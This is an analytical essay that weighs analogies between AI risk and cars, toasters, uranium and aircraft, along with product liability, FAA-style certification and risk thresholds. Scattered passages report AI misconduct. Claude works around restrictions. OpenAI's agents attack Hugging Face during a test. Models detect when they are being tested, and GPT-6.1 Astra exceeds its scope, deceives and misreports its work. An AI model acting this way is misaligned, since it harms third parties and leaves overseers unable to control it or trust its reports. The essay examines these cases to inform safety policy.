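Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints a 1985 passage about a similar bargain that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to put to his first-year students. An evil deity offers the country a gift that will make life more pleasant. The gift can be anything that doesn't save lives, and Calabresi later dropped even that condition. In exchange, the deity will pick a thousand young men and women at random every year to die horribly. Almost all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the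 car, which killed about 55,000 Americans a year.

American road deaths have since fallen. *Pedestrians* (2026), from the road-safety agency NHTSA, counts 39,254 deaths in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians. NHTSA estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025.

Wittasek (2026), a fire-protection engineer, makes the same point in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*. Wittasek describes the car only by the deaths it causes and expects that anyone would turn it down, then notes that nobody sold cars that way. The first American car advertisement, in 1898, carried the words "Dispense With a Horse". But in May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

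Any machine, including AI, would look bad if people heard only about its victims. Calabresi's students heard about a benefit too, but it was vague, and they had to weigh it against a thousand definite deaths. They might have answered differently if he had offered them a specific benefit, such as a way to visit their parents at weekends.

One of his former students found another fault in the story, arguing in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Covid-19, the Evil Genius, and How to Think about Societal Risks* that it turns the listener into a central planner who sentences other people to death. For an individual, 50,000 deaths among 300 million people is a one in 6,000 chance of dying each year, which many might accept in return for a car. Drivers can also improve their own odds, whereas the deity's victims could do nothing to avoid being picked. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) says that a seat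 belt can halve the risk of death and that using a phone makes a crash about four times as likely.

This answer works well for drivers but poorly for the 7,080 pedestrians. According to the WHO page, more than half of the people killed on roads worldwide are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and others with little protection. The risk of extinction is even less of a free choice, because nobody can reduce their share of it by living carefully or refusing to use a chatbot. In this respect it is more like the deity's gift than like driving.

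### One chance in 7,000

WHO estimates that about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year. With 8.2 billion people alive, the yearly extinction risk that would produce the same expected number of deaths is:

1.19 million ÷ 8.2 billion = about 0.000145, or roughly one in 7,000

Anyone who says the risk from AI is like the risk from cars can compare their own estimate with this figure. The median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year, or 400,000 expected deaths a year, a third of the toll on the roads. Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent within a decade is about one in 95 a year, or 86 million expected deaths a year, some 70 times the road toll. LeCun's comparison may therefore work for people who already think the danger is tiny, but for people who agree with Hubinger it is an argument against building the technology.

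For the comparison to hold, the benefits have to be similar too. Cars carry food, workers and patients, and most economies would collapse without them. Measured by the value of a statistical life, American users' gains from generative AI would offset a risk of death of at most one in 18,000, which is a stricter limit.

Even if an AI brought benefits as great as those of cars and carried a yearly extinction risk of exactly one in 7,000, there would still be good reasons to treat it differently. Wittasek puts American road deaths since 1899 at more than four million, and engineers have been able to study those crashes and build safer cars. Nobody would be able to do the same after an extinction.

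The deaths would also follow a different pattern. If each American's risk on the road in 2024 had been independent of everyone else's, chance alone would seldom have moved the total by more than about 600 from its average of 39,000. Real totals vary more, because habits and conditions change for many drivers at once. NHTSA recorded a rise from 39,007 deaths in 2020 to 43,230 in 2021, but hospitals and insurers can plan for a year like that. The AI would have a 1 in 7,000 chance each year of killing everyone, and would otherwise kill nobody. Over a century, that amounts to a 1.4 per cent chance of extinction, while driving at today's rate would kill about 119 million people worldwide and leave billions alive.

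Keating (2005), in *Pricelessness and Life*, also raises an objection about fairness in reply to Calabresi. Calabresi gives the example of the tunnel under Mont Blanc, which shortened the journey from Rome to Paris, but whose builders knew that about one man would die for every kilometre. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify sacrificing a few people for a small convenience if enough others enjoy it. Keating thinks this is unfair to the few. He argues that people may put others in significant danger only for something comparably valuable, such as saving other lives.

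He finds two stricter standards in American law. The feasibility standard requires people to reduce a risk until further precautions would threaten the survival of the activity itself. The safety standard requires them to reduce it until the activity can be called safe. The feasibility standard would be a bad one for extinction risks, because it would let a company run a deadly machine that nobody knew how to make safer. The safety standard would forbid this, and it seems the better rule when the people at risk include everyone who gains nothing from the machine.

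### A car without brakes

LeCun had already used a car to make a different argument. In a Facebook post quoted in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he said that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes and no regard for safety. He compared this to building a car with no seat belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off.

Muehlhauser replied that LeCun had misunderstood the worry. LeCun wrote about an AI designed to be malevolent, whereas the people he was answering feared harm as a side effect. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that if a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. People may care about some of those variables.

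For example, suppose a self-driving car's score depends only on how soon it arrives. The car controls its speed, its route and its distance from cyclists, but the score doesn't include cyclists' safety. If passing within a centimetre of a cyclist saves half a second, the car scores higher by doing so. Even if the car has excellent brakes, its software will rarely use them, because braking usually delays arrival.

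A test drive would immediately reveal that a car had no brakes, so LeCun is probably right about simple mistakes in simple machines. His claim that so many errors wouldn't happen together is harder to defend. In the July attack on Hugging Face, several precautions were missing or failed at once, and none of the lapses was as stupid as leaving out the brakes.

### Toasters, knives and phone chargers

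The best-known comparison of AI to a kitchen appliance comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the web-browser company Netscape. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he says that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive, and that it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he meant the essay as an answer to a "hysterical freakout" among politicians.

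His argument counts against the films in which a machine becomes conscious and decides it hates people. There is no good reason to expect software to hate people, and a model does nothing until a computer runs it.

But a thing can behave as though it has a goal without being alive. An oven does this in a small way. If someone leaves the door open, an oven set to 180 degrees heats for longer to make up the difference. The oven is harmless because it has only one way to reach its target, whereas an agent that can write programs, send messages and search the web has many. In most of the cases that Anthropic reported in October 2026, Claude met a restriction and worked around it. The toaster comparison therefore fails on the fifth question, whether or not the machine is alive.

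*AI Is NOT A Threat* compares AI with a pocket knife and argues that AI is only an extension of human intelligence, because people decide what a system is for before they build it. But deciding what a system is for doesn't determine how it will pursue that purpose. OpenAI, for example, wanted its agents to take a test, but they broke into another company. An article in Communications of the ACM separates the harm people do by misusing "a rock or a knife or nuclear energy" from the danger that AI itself is supposed to pose. This is the distinction between misuse and loss of control, and knives can illustrate only misuse.

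Campaigners for stricter rules also compare chatbots to household goods. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) says that chatbots are products, and that companies should answer for the harm they do "just like a charger that starts a fire". Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* objects that toys must meet rigorous safety standards while chatbots remain largely unrestricted. Andreessen used an appliance comparison to argue against new laws, but appliances already have to meet many legal requirements.

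### From hammers to uranium

Carlini thinks that calling something a tool doesn't settle whether people should have access to it. He dislikes blaming software for what people do with it. Nobody blames a debugger, a program for finding mistakes in other programs, when somebody uses it to attack a computer. He would never restrict access to debuggers or hammers. But he doesn't want people enriching uranium in their garages, because uranium, though also a tool, can do so much harm.

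Carlini ranks tools by how much damage they could do. LLMs still seem to him to belong near the low end, with hammers, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to promise that they will never be as harmful as a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI already act as if LLMs might become that harmful. He says both companies run automatic checks on most or all of their traffic to catch people seeking help with biological weapons.

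The spectrum is a better way to think about misuse than a comparison with any single object, because a model can move along it as it improves. Hammers are no more dangerous today than they were in 2023, but today's models can find flaws that the models of 2023 could not. Uranium is an imperfect guide to regulation, because enriching it takes rare materials and large machines that inspectors can look for, whereas anyone can copy a model's files once a company has published them.

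### How courts judge a defective product

In many American states, judges and juries use the risk-utility test to decide whether a useful product is too dangerous. They weigh the dangers of a design against its usefulness, and ask whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer design without spoiling the product. A toaster that catches fire fails the test if a cheap switch would have prevented it, but a kitchen knife passes even though it cuts people, because a blunt one would be useless.

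Negligence law contains a related rule, which Judge Learned Hand wrote as a formula. As *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* explains, it is negligent to take a risk when:

B < P × L

B is the burden of avoiding the risk, P the probability of the loss and L its size. The standard example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car that could explode after a crash. Ford argued that it wasn't negligent to leave out a safety feature costing $11 a car. Fitting such a part to a million cars would cost $11 million. If a life is worth $10 million, leaving the part out is negligent when it could be expected to prevent at least two deaths, but not when it would prevent only one.

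Juries hate this sort of reasoning. Keating quotes lawyers' advice that a manufacturer should almost never defend a dangerous feature by saying that a safer design would have cost too much, because it will probably lose and may also have to pay punitive damages.

People who sue chatbot companies use these ideas. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the main claims:

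- The chatbot's design makes it unreasonably dangerous.
- The company knew of risks, especially to children, and failed to warn users or parents.
- The company released the product without adequate tests and safeguards, although it could have foreseen the harm.
- The company advertised the chatbot as safe for children while hiding its risks.

The risk-utility test fits such cases well because it makes both sides discuss a specific alternative. Discussing the lawsuit over the 16-year-old's suicide, Carlini thought that even a bare refusal would have been better than the replies ChatGPT allegedly gave. A refusal costs almost nothing to produce. Its main drawback is for other users, such as a novelist writing about suicide or a lonely person who needs an answer, and a court could hear evidence about how refusals affect them. Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies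 Liable* describes a bill that would make AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

Lawsuits can give companies a reason to prevent ordinary harms, and probably some large ones, but they are much weaker protection against extinction. A lawsuit needs a survivor to bring it and a defendant with enough money to pay, and no company could pay for billions of deaths. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* also warns that treating AI as a product can leave out dangers that arise during development. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before there was a product for customers to buy.

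### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best case for treating AI like earlier technologies in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a tool, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. They call AI a normal technology, but they use the same term for electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant.

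Their first argument is that new technology takes effect slowly, because after researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products and people have to change how they work. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factories had to change their layouts to benefit. Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A program called AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but they took more than two decades to develop, because nobody could let them practise freely on public roads.

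The second argument separates what a system can do from the power people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may grow indefinitely, but they think society should concentrate on limiting its power. A famous thought experiment imagines an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole world to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips quickly and steals them from the shop. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get anything important to run. Engineers can add fail-safes, automatic cut-offs and rules that give each program only the access it needs.

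They also think that the market often punishes carelessness. Among self-driving companies, Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They give social media as a counterexample. People know whom to blame when a car hits somebody, but researchers still argue about what harm news feeds have done, and regulators were slow to act.

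Finally, they object to calculations that multiply a probability of doom by the number of people alive, because no record of past AI catastrophes supports the probability. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that more research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They argue that governments should meanwhile build resilience through defences that help whether the attacker is a person or a machine, such as better email filters against AI-written fraud and screening of orders for materials that could make a bioweapon.

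Much of this fits current models well. Most companies in the McKinsey survey still hadn't earned any extra profit from AI, which is consistent with slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Experiments so far have mostly measured opinions, so they haven't refuted it.

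The argument from slow adoption is less reassuring about risks inside the laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks come mainly from putting AI to use, but OpenAI's agents were able to attack an outside company without first being adopted by a hospital or bank. AI that speeds up AI research doesn't need outside customers either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of this research to increase gradually, but the share led by Claude at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months.

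The paperclip thief is an example of a machine that fails early. The example doesn't cover a machine that behaves well in small jobs because it can recognise a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that investigators can look inside a model and use other AI systems to catch it. Those methods may work. But a company that gives a system more responsibility because of its record needs that record to reflect how the system behaves in real use, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

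A risk that is speculative in the essay's sense can still be large. A two per cent chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth was enough to make astronomers look again. They could measure it without bringing it any closer, but a company might have to build a superhuman AI to find out whether it is dangerous. The essay also leaves out military AI, although armies are among the organisations most likely to give a machine dangerous powers.

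The main question is whether people will keep withholding that power. In Baum's gradual takeover scenario, firms willingly give it to systems that have performed well so far. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the danger of losing control to discourage this, because unreliable AI is bad for business. They are probably right about AI that fails often, but firms would find it much harder to withhold power from an AI that almost never failed.

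Their advice to make powerful models widely available is also a gamble. Wide availability would stop a few companies from controlling the models and would help defenders, but the two authors concede in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

### What an analogy can establish

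People compare AI to many things besides cars and toasters. In a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 ways of describing it, including as a brain, an alien, a weapon, a slave and the new electricity. He thinks such descriptions affect what inventors build, what scholars study, which problems politicians take up, how officials approach those problems, and how judges apply the law.

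In copyright cases, for example, artists suing the makers of image generators have called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Their opponents say that a generator is more like an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none. A judge who accepts the collage comparison is more likely to find that the companies copied the work. But comparisons can have limited influence. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read descriptions of crime as either a beast or a virus. Those who read the virus version were more supportive of public-health measures, but most of them still preferred law and order.

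Maas holds that no analogy is wrong in itself, only more or less suitable for a purpose. But Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies when they discuss AI risk. He took most of his examples from people who fear that risk.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a carefully raised creature could turn on people, but it gives no reason to think that an AI probably will. Barnett made the same objection to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, and people now pursue many other things, so some researchers expect a trained AI to drift from its training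 in the same way. Barnett thought that a person's learning over a lifetime might be an equally good and less frightening comparison.

He also noticed a double standard. People who worry about AI are quick to explain why it isn't like a toaster or Google Maps. Cotra's explanation is that programmers wrote Google Maps to do what it does, whereas nobody writes an AI's behaviour line by line. This is a good point, and the test includes it as the fourth question, but it doesn't make AI any more like a chimpanzee.

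Barnett wanted detailed arguments about real systems instead. He expected AIs to learn from human writing, fill jobs designed for people, and face constant inspection and increasing regulation. One reader answered that this forecast was no more rigorous than an analogy, because calling it a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends still depends on an intuition about which trends will continue. The reader added that an analogy at least shows where the intuition comes from.

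Barnett's advice is easiest to follow for current models, because anyone can test whether Claude resembles a chimpanzee. Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist, so people will keep using comparisons, and some are useful. Road deaths can help check whether a person who has already settled on a probability that AI will kill everyone would accept the same danger from a car, but they are not evidence of how high that probability is.

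## Testing the comparison with aircraft, and setting a limit on risk

People compare AI to aircraft when they argue for trusting it, fearing it or regulating it. The comparison deserves a close look because aviation regulators have written down how much risk is too much, and engineers can show that a plane stays below that limit. Nobody has yet both set such a limit for AI and shown that a system stays below it.

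### Turbojets in 1930

Asked how anyone will make superhuman AI safe, Yann LeCun has replied that nobody in 1930 could have said how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one. Jet engines later became extremely reliable, and he expects engineers to make AI safe in the same way, as they build it. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point in a 2016 interview with Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer. He said that people built planes first and dealt with flight safety afterwards, and that nobody would have built a plane if safety had come first.

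History supports part of this. When the British engineer Frank Whittle first ran a jet engine on a test bench in 1937, it sped up out of control and kept running after he cut off the fuel, because leaked fuel had pooled inside it. He could hardly have predicted this in 1930. Passenger jets brought more unexpected problems. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate repeated flights until the metal tore. Manufacturers later used the findings to build stronger cabins.

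Zuckerberg's version is too simple. The Wright brothers flew gliders for three years and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel before they fitted an engine, partly because a glider crash had killed the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in the 1920s, long before anyone flew a jet.

LeCun is right that engineers can't work out all of a machine's faults in advance. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Whittle's engine stopped once it had burned the spilt fuel, and airlines could ground the remaining Comets. If an AI took permanent control, nobody could try again. This is a main reason Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the problem is so hard, since researchers would have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered.

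The strength of this reply depends on whether dangerous AI gives warnings. If systems improve gradually, people may see small losses of control before a large one. The attack on Hugging Face was one such warning. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and expand its monitoring, which resembles the response to the Comet crashes. This approach would fail with a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control, because there would be no small failures to learn from first.

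LeCun's comparison also fits LLMs less well than it fits superhuman AI, because anyone can test an LLM today, while nobody had a turbojet to test in 1930.

### The technologies that people remember

Arguments from aviation also suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only by the cases that survived. In the usual example, the statistician Abraham Wald studied the damage to American bombers that had returned from missions during the Second World War. Few had holes in their engines. He reasoned that engine hits must be especially dangerous, because most bombers hit there had never come back.

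Airliners turned out well, but a fair sample of technologies to compare with AI would also include some that turned out badly, such as passenger airships and leaded petrol. After the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, airlines largely abandoned airships instead of making them safe. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, despite warnings from doctors, and it harmed children for decades before governments banned it.

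Even a fair sample of past technologies would include none that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study them. This would be true even if the danger had been considerable. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that a new technology won't cause extinction, though that doesn't make extinction likely. The historical record is much better evidence about disasters that leave survivors.

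### Boarding a plane that its engineers distrust

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari, with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, used an aircraft comparison to argue the opposite in the *New York Times*. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it give it a 10 per cent chance of crashing and killing everyone. They wrote that half of the more than 700 AI academics and researchers in a 2022 survey had put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from future AI at 10 per cent or more.

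The research group AI Impacts ran that survey, an earlier round of the one by Grace and colleagues. The group contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. Each person saw only some of the questions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out soon after the essay appeared that only 162 people had answered the question with the 10 per cent median, which concerned humans being unable to control future AI. "Half the engineers" therefore means about 81 people. The median was 5 per cent on a broader question that covered the same outcome by any route.

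A sample of 162 has some value. If the respondents were a random selection of researchers, the true share giving 10 per cent or more would probably be between 42 and 58 per cent. It matters more that most people who received the survey didn't reply, and that those who did had published on machine learning, which makes them more like people who write papers on aerodynamics than the engineers of a particular plane. They were also estimating the danger of future AI, with no deadline, whereas the passenger is about to board a plane that already exists.

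The 10 per cent figure also means something different in the two cases, because an aircraft engineer would have test results and failure rates to support it, while the AI researchers had no comparable measurements. No regulator would let a plane with that risk fly. If the chance of a fatal failure is one in a billion per hour, it is one in 100 million over a ten-hour flight, which is ten million times smaller than 10 per cent.

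A closer comparison would be with a new kind of aircraft, not yet built, that will carry everyone on Earth. Suppose about half of the aerodynamics researchers who answered a question about it think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that an aircraft of this kind will eventually crash. This would hardly justify avoiding existing planes, but it would be a very good reason to inspect the new design before anyone boards.

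### Certifying a model like an airliner

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses aircraft as a model for such inspections. He thinks AI is best compared, "at least at the current stage", to cars, airplanes or drugs. Modern economies need all of them, but they can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated.

Until recently Amodei had mostly asked for laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and tests. He feared that stricter laws would require pointless work and miss the real dangers, as had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed how well models could find software flaws. He now wants a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator:

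- Developers must submit any model above a set amount of training computation to a qualified outside tester.
- The tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.
- The government can block or reverse a release that poses an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds.
- Either a government agency does the testing, or private organisations do it under government inspection.
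- Developers must protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

This is a better use of the comparison than LeCun's or Harari's because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how dangerous a model is. But a model can do harm before its release, while an airliner can hardly hurt the public before it leaves the ground. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a power to block releases would not have prevented that. Amodei's security and reporting rules would help, but a regulator would also need to watch what happens inside the laboratory.

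Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator relying on others to do the checking. The FAA left much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would correct such a fault within seconds. Amodei's testers would be outsiders, which is better, but a private firm that wants more work from AI companies may be reluctant to fail their models. The FAA could at least ground every 737 MAX in the country, but nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

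Critics say that rules of this kind favour the companies already in the lead. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks wrote this before Amodei's essay, but critics could say the same of the new proposal, which Anthropic intends to support with substantial funding.

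The economics behind this complaint are sound. If the tests cost $20 million, they add 1 per cent to the cost of a $2 billion model but double the cost of a $20 million one. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and the expense of certifying a new design is one reason they have so few competitors. A computing threshold would exempt start-ups that train small models. It would do less for companies that publish large models for anyone to download, because they could not recall a model if the regulator ordered it. Anthropic's stake in the rules is a good reason for other people to write the details, but it doesn't show that testing is unnecessary.

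Amodei expects the comparison with aircraft to stop working, perhaps soon. He warns that the most powerful systems may come to threaten humanity itself, as "weaponizable nuclear materials" do, and might then need more aggressive rules. Any airline can buy a plane that has passed its tests, but governments restrict who may possess plutonium at all. He doesn't specify what the stricter rules would be or how to recognise that AI has moved from one class to the other, which would require somebody to set a threshold.

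### One failure in a billion hours

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold from a 1988 FAA document. Under that threshold, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators reached this figure by a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures in the plane's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. New designs were to do no worse. The regulators assumed that a plane might have about 100 different system failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally:

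1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the plane as a whole, and the 100 was an arbitrary choice.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test a plane for that long. Instead, engineers calculate the plane's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a plane can steer as long as one of its three hydraulic systems works, and each fails about once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. The engineers can trust the 0.001 because they have run thousands of similar pumps and understand how a pump works.

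Risk estimates can go wrong by assuming that failures are independent. In 1989 part of the tail engine on a United Airlines DC-10 shattered, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. The pilots steered with the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where 112 of the 296 people on board died.

Nobody can make this sort of calculation for an LLM, because nobody knows how to divide its behaviour into parts with known failure rates. Adding a second copy of the model to check the first doesn't solve the problem. Two copies that each miss one dangerous action in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 only if their mistakes are independent, and a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the other.

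Testing the whole model would take too long. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a catastrophe happens less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need three billion trials without one. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including use by criminals, which is difficult because current models sometimes detect that they are being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and a successor in November, so the evidence would be out of date before the trials had finished.

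Aviation has a similar problem with ordinary software, because nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a large program contains a fatal mistake. So regulators require more careful design, review and testing when a mistake would do more harm, and they don't ask for a probability. This is a good precedent for AI rules that don't depend on one. But an LLM's developers can't trace its billions of connection strengths to written requirements, as aircraft programmers can with each piece of code.

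### What people put up with

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mostly chosen their risk limits by copying other industries. Some have looked at the risks people already accept, and a few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The yearly probability regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Extending these limits to extinction gives absurdly small numbers. Killing eight billion people is eight million times worse than killing 1,000, even if future generations are ignored. Dividing the most lenient limit by eight million gives one in eight trillion a year. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so people already live with a far greater danger. Nobody could show that a machine met such a strict limit, and meeting it would make humanity little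 safer than meeting a limit of one in a billion a year.

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find a better basis in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, a 1969 paper in *Science*. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying, skiing and hunting with their benefits, which he estimated from what people spent on them or earned from them. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with the same benefits. He also found that the risk they accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

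Road users worldwide face about a one in 7,000 risk of dying on the road each year. If road risks were all voluntary, Starr's first result would set the limit for an equally beneficial but involuntary technology at one in seven million. An AI with that yearly chance of killing everyone would cause about 1,200 expected deaths a year. But under his second result, the cube rule, an AI company could raise the limit 1,000-fold, back to one in 7,000, by persuading people that its product was ten times as beneficial as the car.

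Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues challenged Starr's method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns, and to say how safe each ought to be. The participants thought most of the 30 were too dangerous. As Starr had found, they wanted stricter limits on involuntary risks, but also on risks that were unfamiliar, poorly understood or hard to control.

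The views of 76 Oregonians aren't enough to set a limit for the world, but the criticism is strong. People may live with a danger because they don't know about it, have no alternative or lack the power to change it. This also weakens LeCun's suggestion that AI will be worth its risks as driving is, since it's unclear whether people consider today's road deaths acceptable. Both studies suggest that the limit should be stricter for AI than for cars, because the danger from AI is mostly involuntary and few people understand it, but neither can show how much stricter it should be.

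### Limits on computing, capability and risk

A limit on AI doesn't have to be a probability. Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds:

| Limit on | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers can measure it, and forecast it before training | It is a very rough guide to danger |
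| Capability | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity | Researchers can test for it | It leaves out how likely anyone is to do harm |
| Risk | Aviation's one in a billion | It limits the harm itself | It needs an estimate that nobody can yet make reliably |

They recommend using a computing limit only to pick out models that need a closer look. A regulator or company should then set a risk threshold, work out which capability would push the risk above it, and test for that capability.

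Suppose a government decides that no model may add more than one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic. Ten groups a year try to start one, and without AI each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, so the total chance is about one in 10,000. A model that can only summarise textbooks raises each group's chance by 5 per cent. That adds one in 200,000 to the total, which is within the limit. A model that can find mistakes in laboratory work triples each group's chance, which adds two in 10,000, or 20 times the limit. This ability therefore becomes the capability threshold, and the developer may release a model that has it only with safeguards that remove at least 95 per cent of the added risk.

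All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not settle them. They also warn that a company facing a firm limit has a reason to produce a low estimate of its risk. A regulator could make it harder for the company to skew the estimate by having separate experts estimate each step without seeing the whole calculation.

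Their plan is better than choosing capability limits by instinct, because people must state how much harm each limit is meant to prevent. It is more useful for biological weapons than for a takeover, because experts have no past rate of takeovers to start from.

### Promises made in advance

Carlini sets a simpler kind of threshold for his own opinions by writing them as if-then statements. For example, he supports publishing LLMs for anyone to download, as long as they can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. Choosing the response in advance is even more useful for companies because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, they have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they have found is acceptable.

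A good if-then statement needs a trigger that its author can't easily explain away. The words "easily" and "as harmful as" leave a lot of room for argument. A stricter version might read, "If untrained people with a model complete the steps of a laboratory trial twice as often as people with only the internet, I will oppose publishing that model." This would require a much larger trial than the 2025 trial, which could easily have missed a doubling.

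Competition can also weaken the promise. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little if another sells the same thing. But if every company has such a clause, one careless competitor can lead all the others to loosen their limits. A law binding all of them would largely solve this problem in the countries that enforce it.

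### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows how some of these limits work in practice. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level required stronger safeguards but did not forbid a release, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The company had also introduced alignment tests that could block a model before its own staff used it.

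OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, to do more demanding work with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the earlier model, gives an idea of how the company tests such models. It lists tests of whether the model respected warnings, whether it left a planted security weakness alone during a difficult hacking exercise, and whether it deceived users when its search tool was broken. Other tests covered realistic office work and unintended communication between agents.

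On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it described its work to users. Stanciuc reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described inaccurately what it had done. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that it also went beyond its instructions without checking back.

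These faults are much worse together than apart. A user can restore a file that an agent deleted without permission if the agent reports the deletion, but if it reports that everything went to plan, the user may not find out until the backup is gone too.

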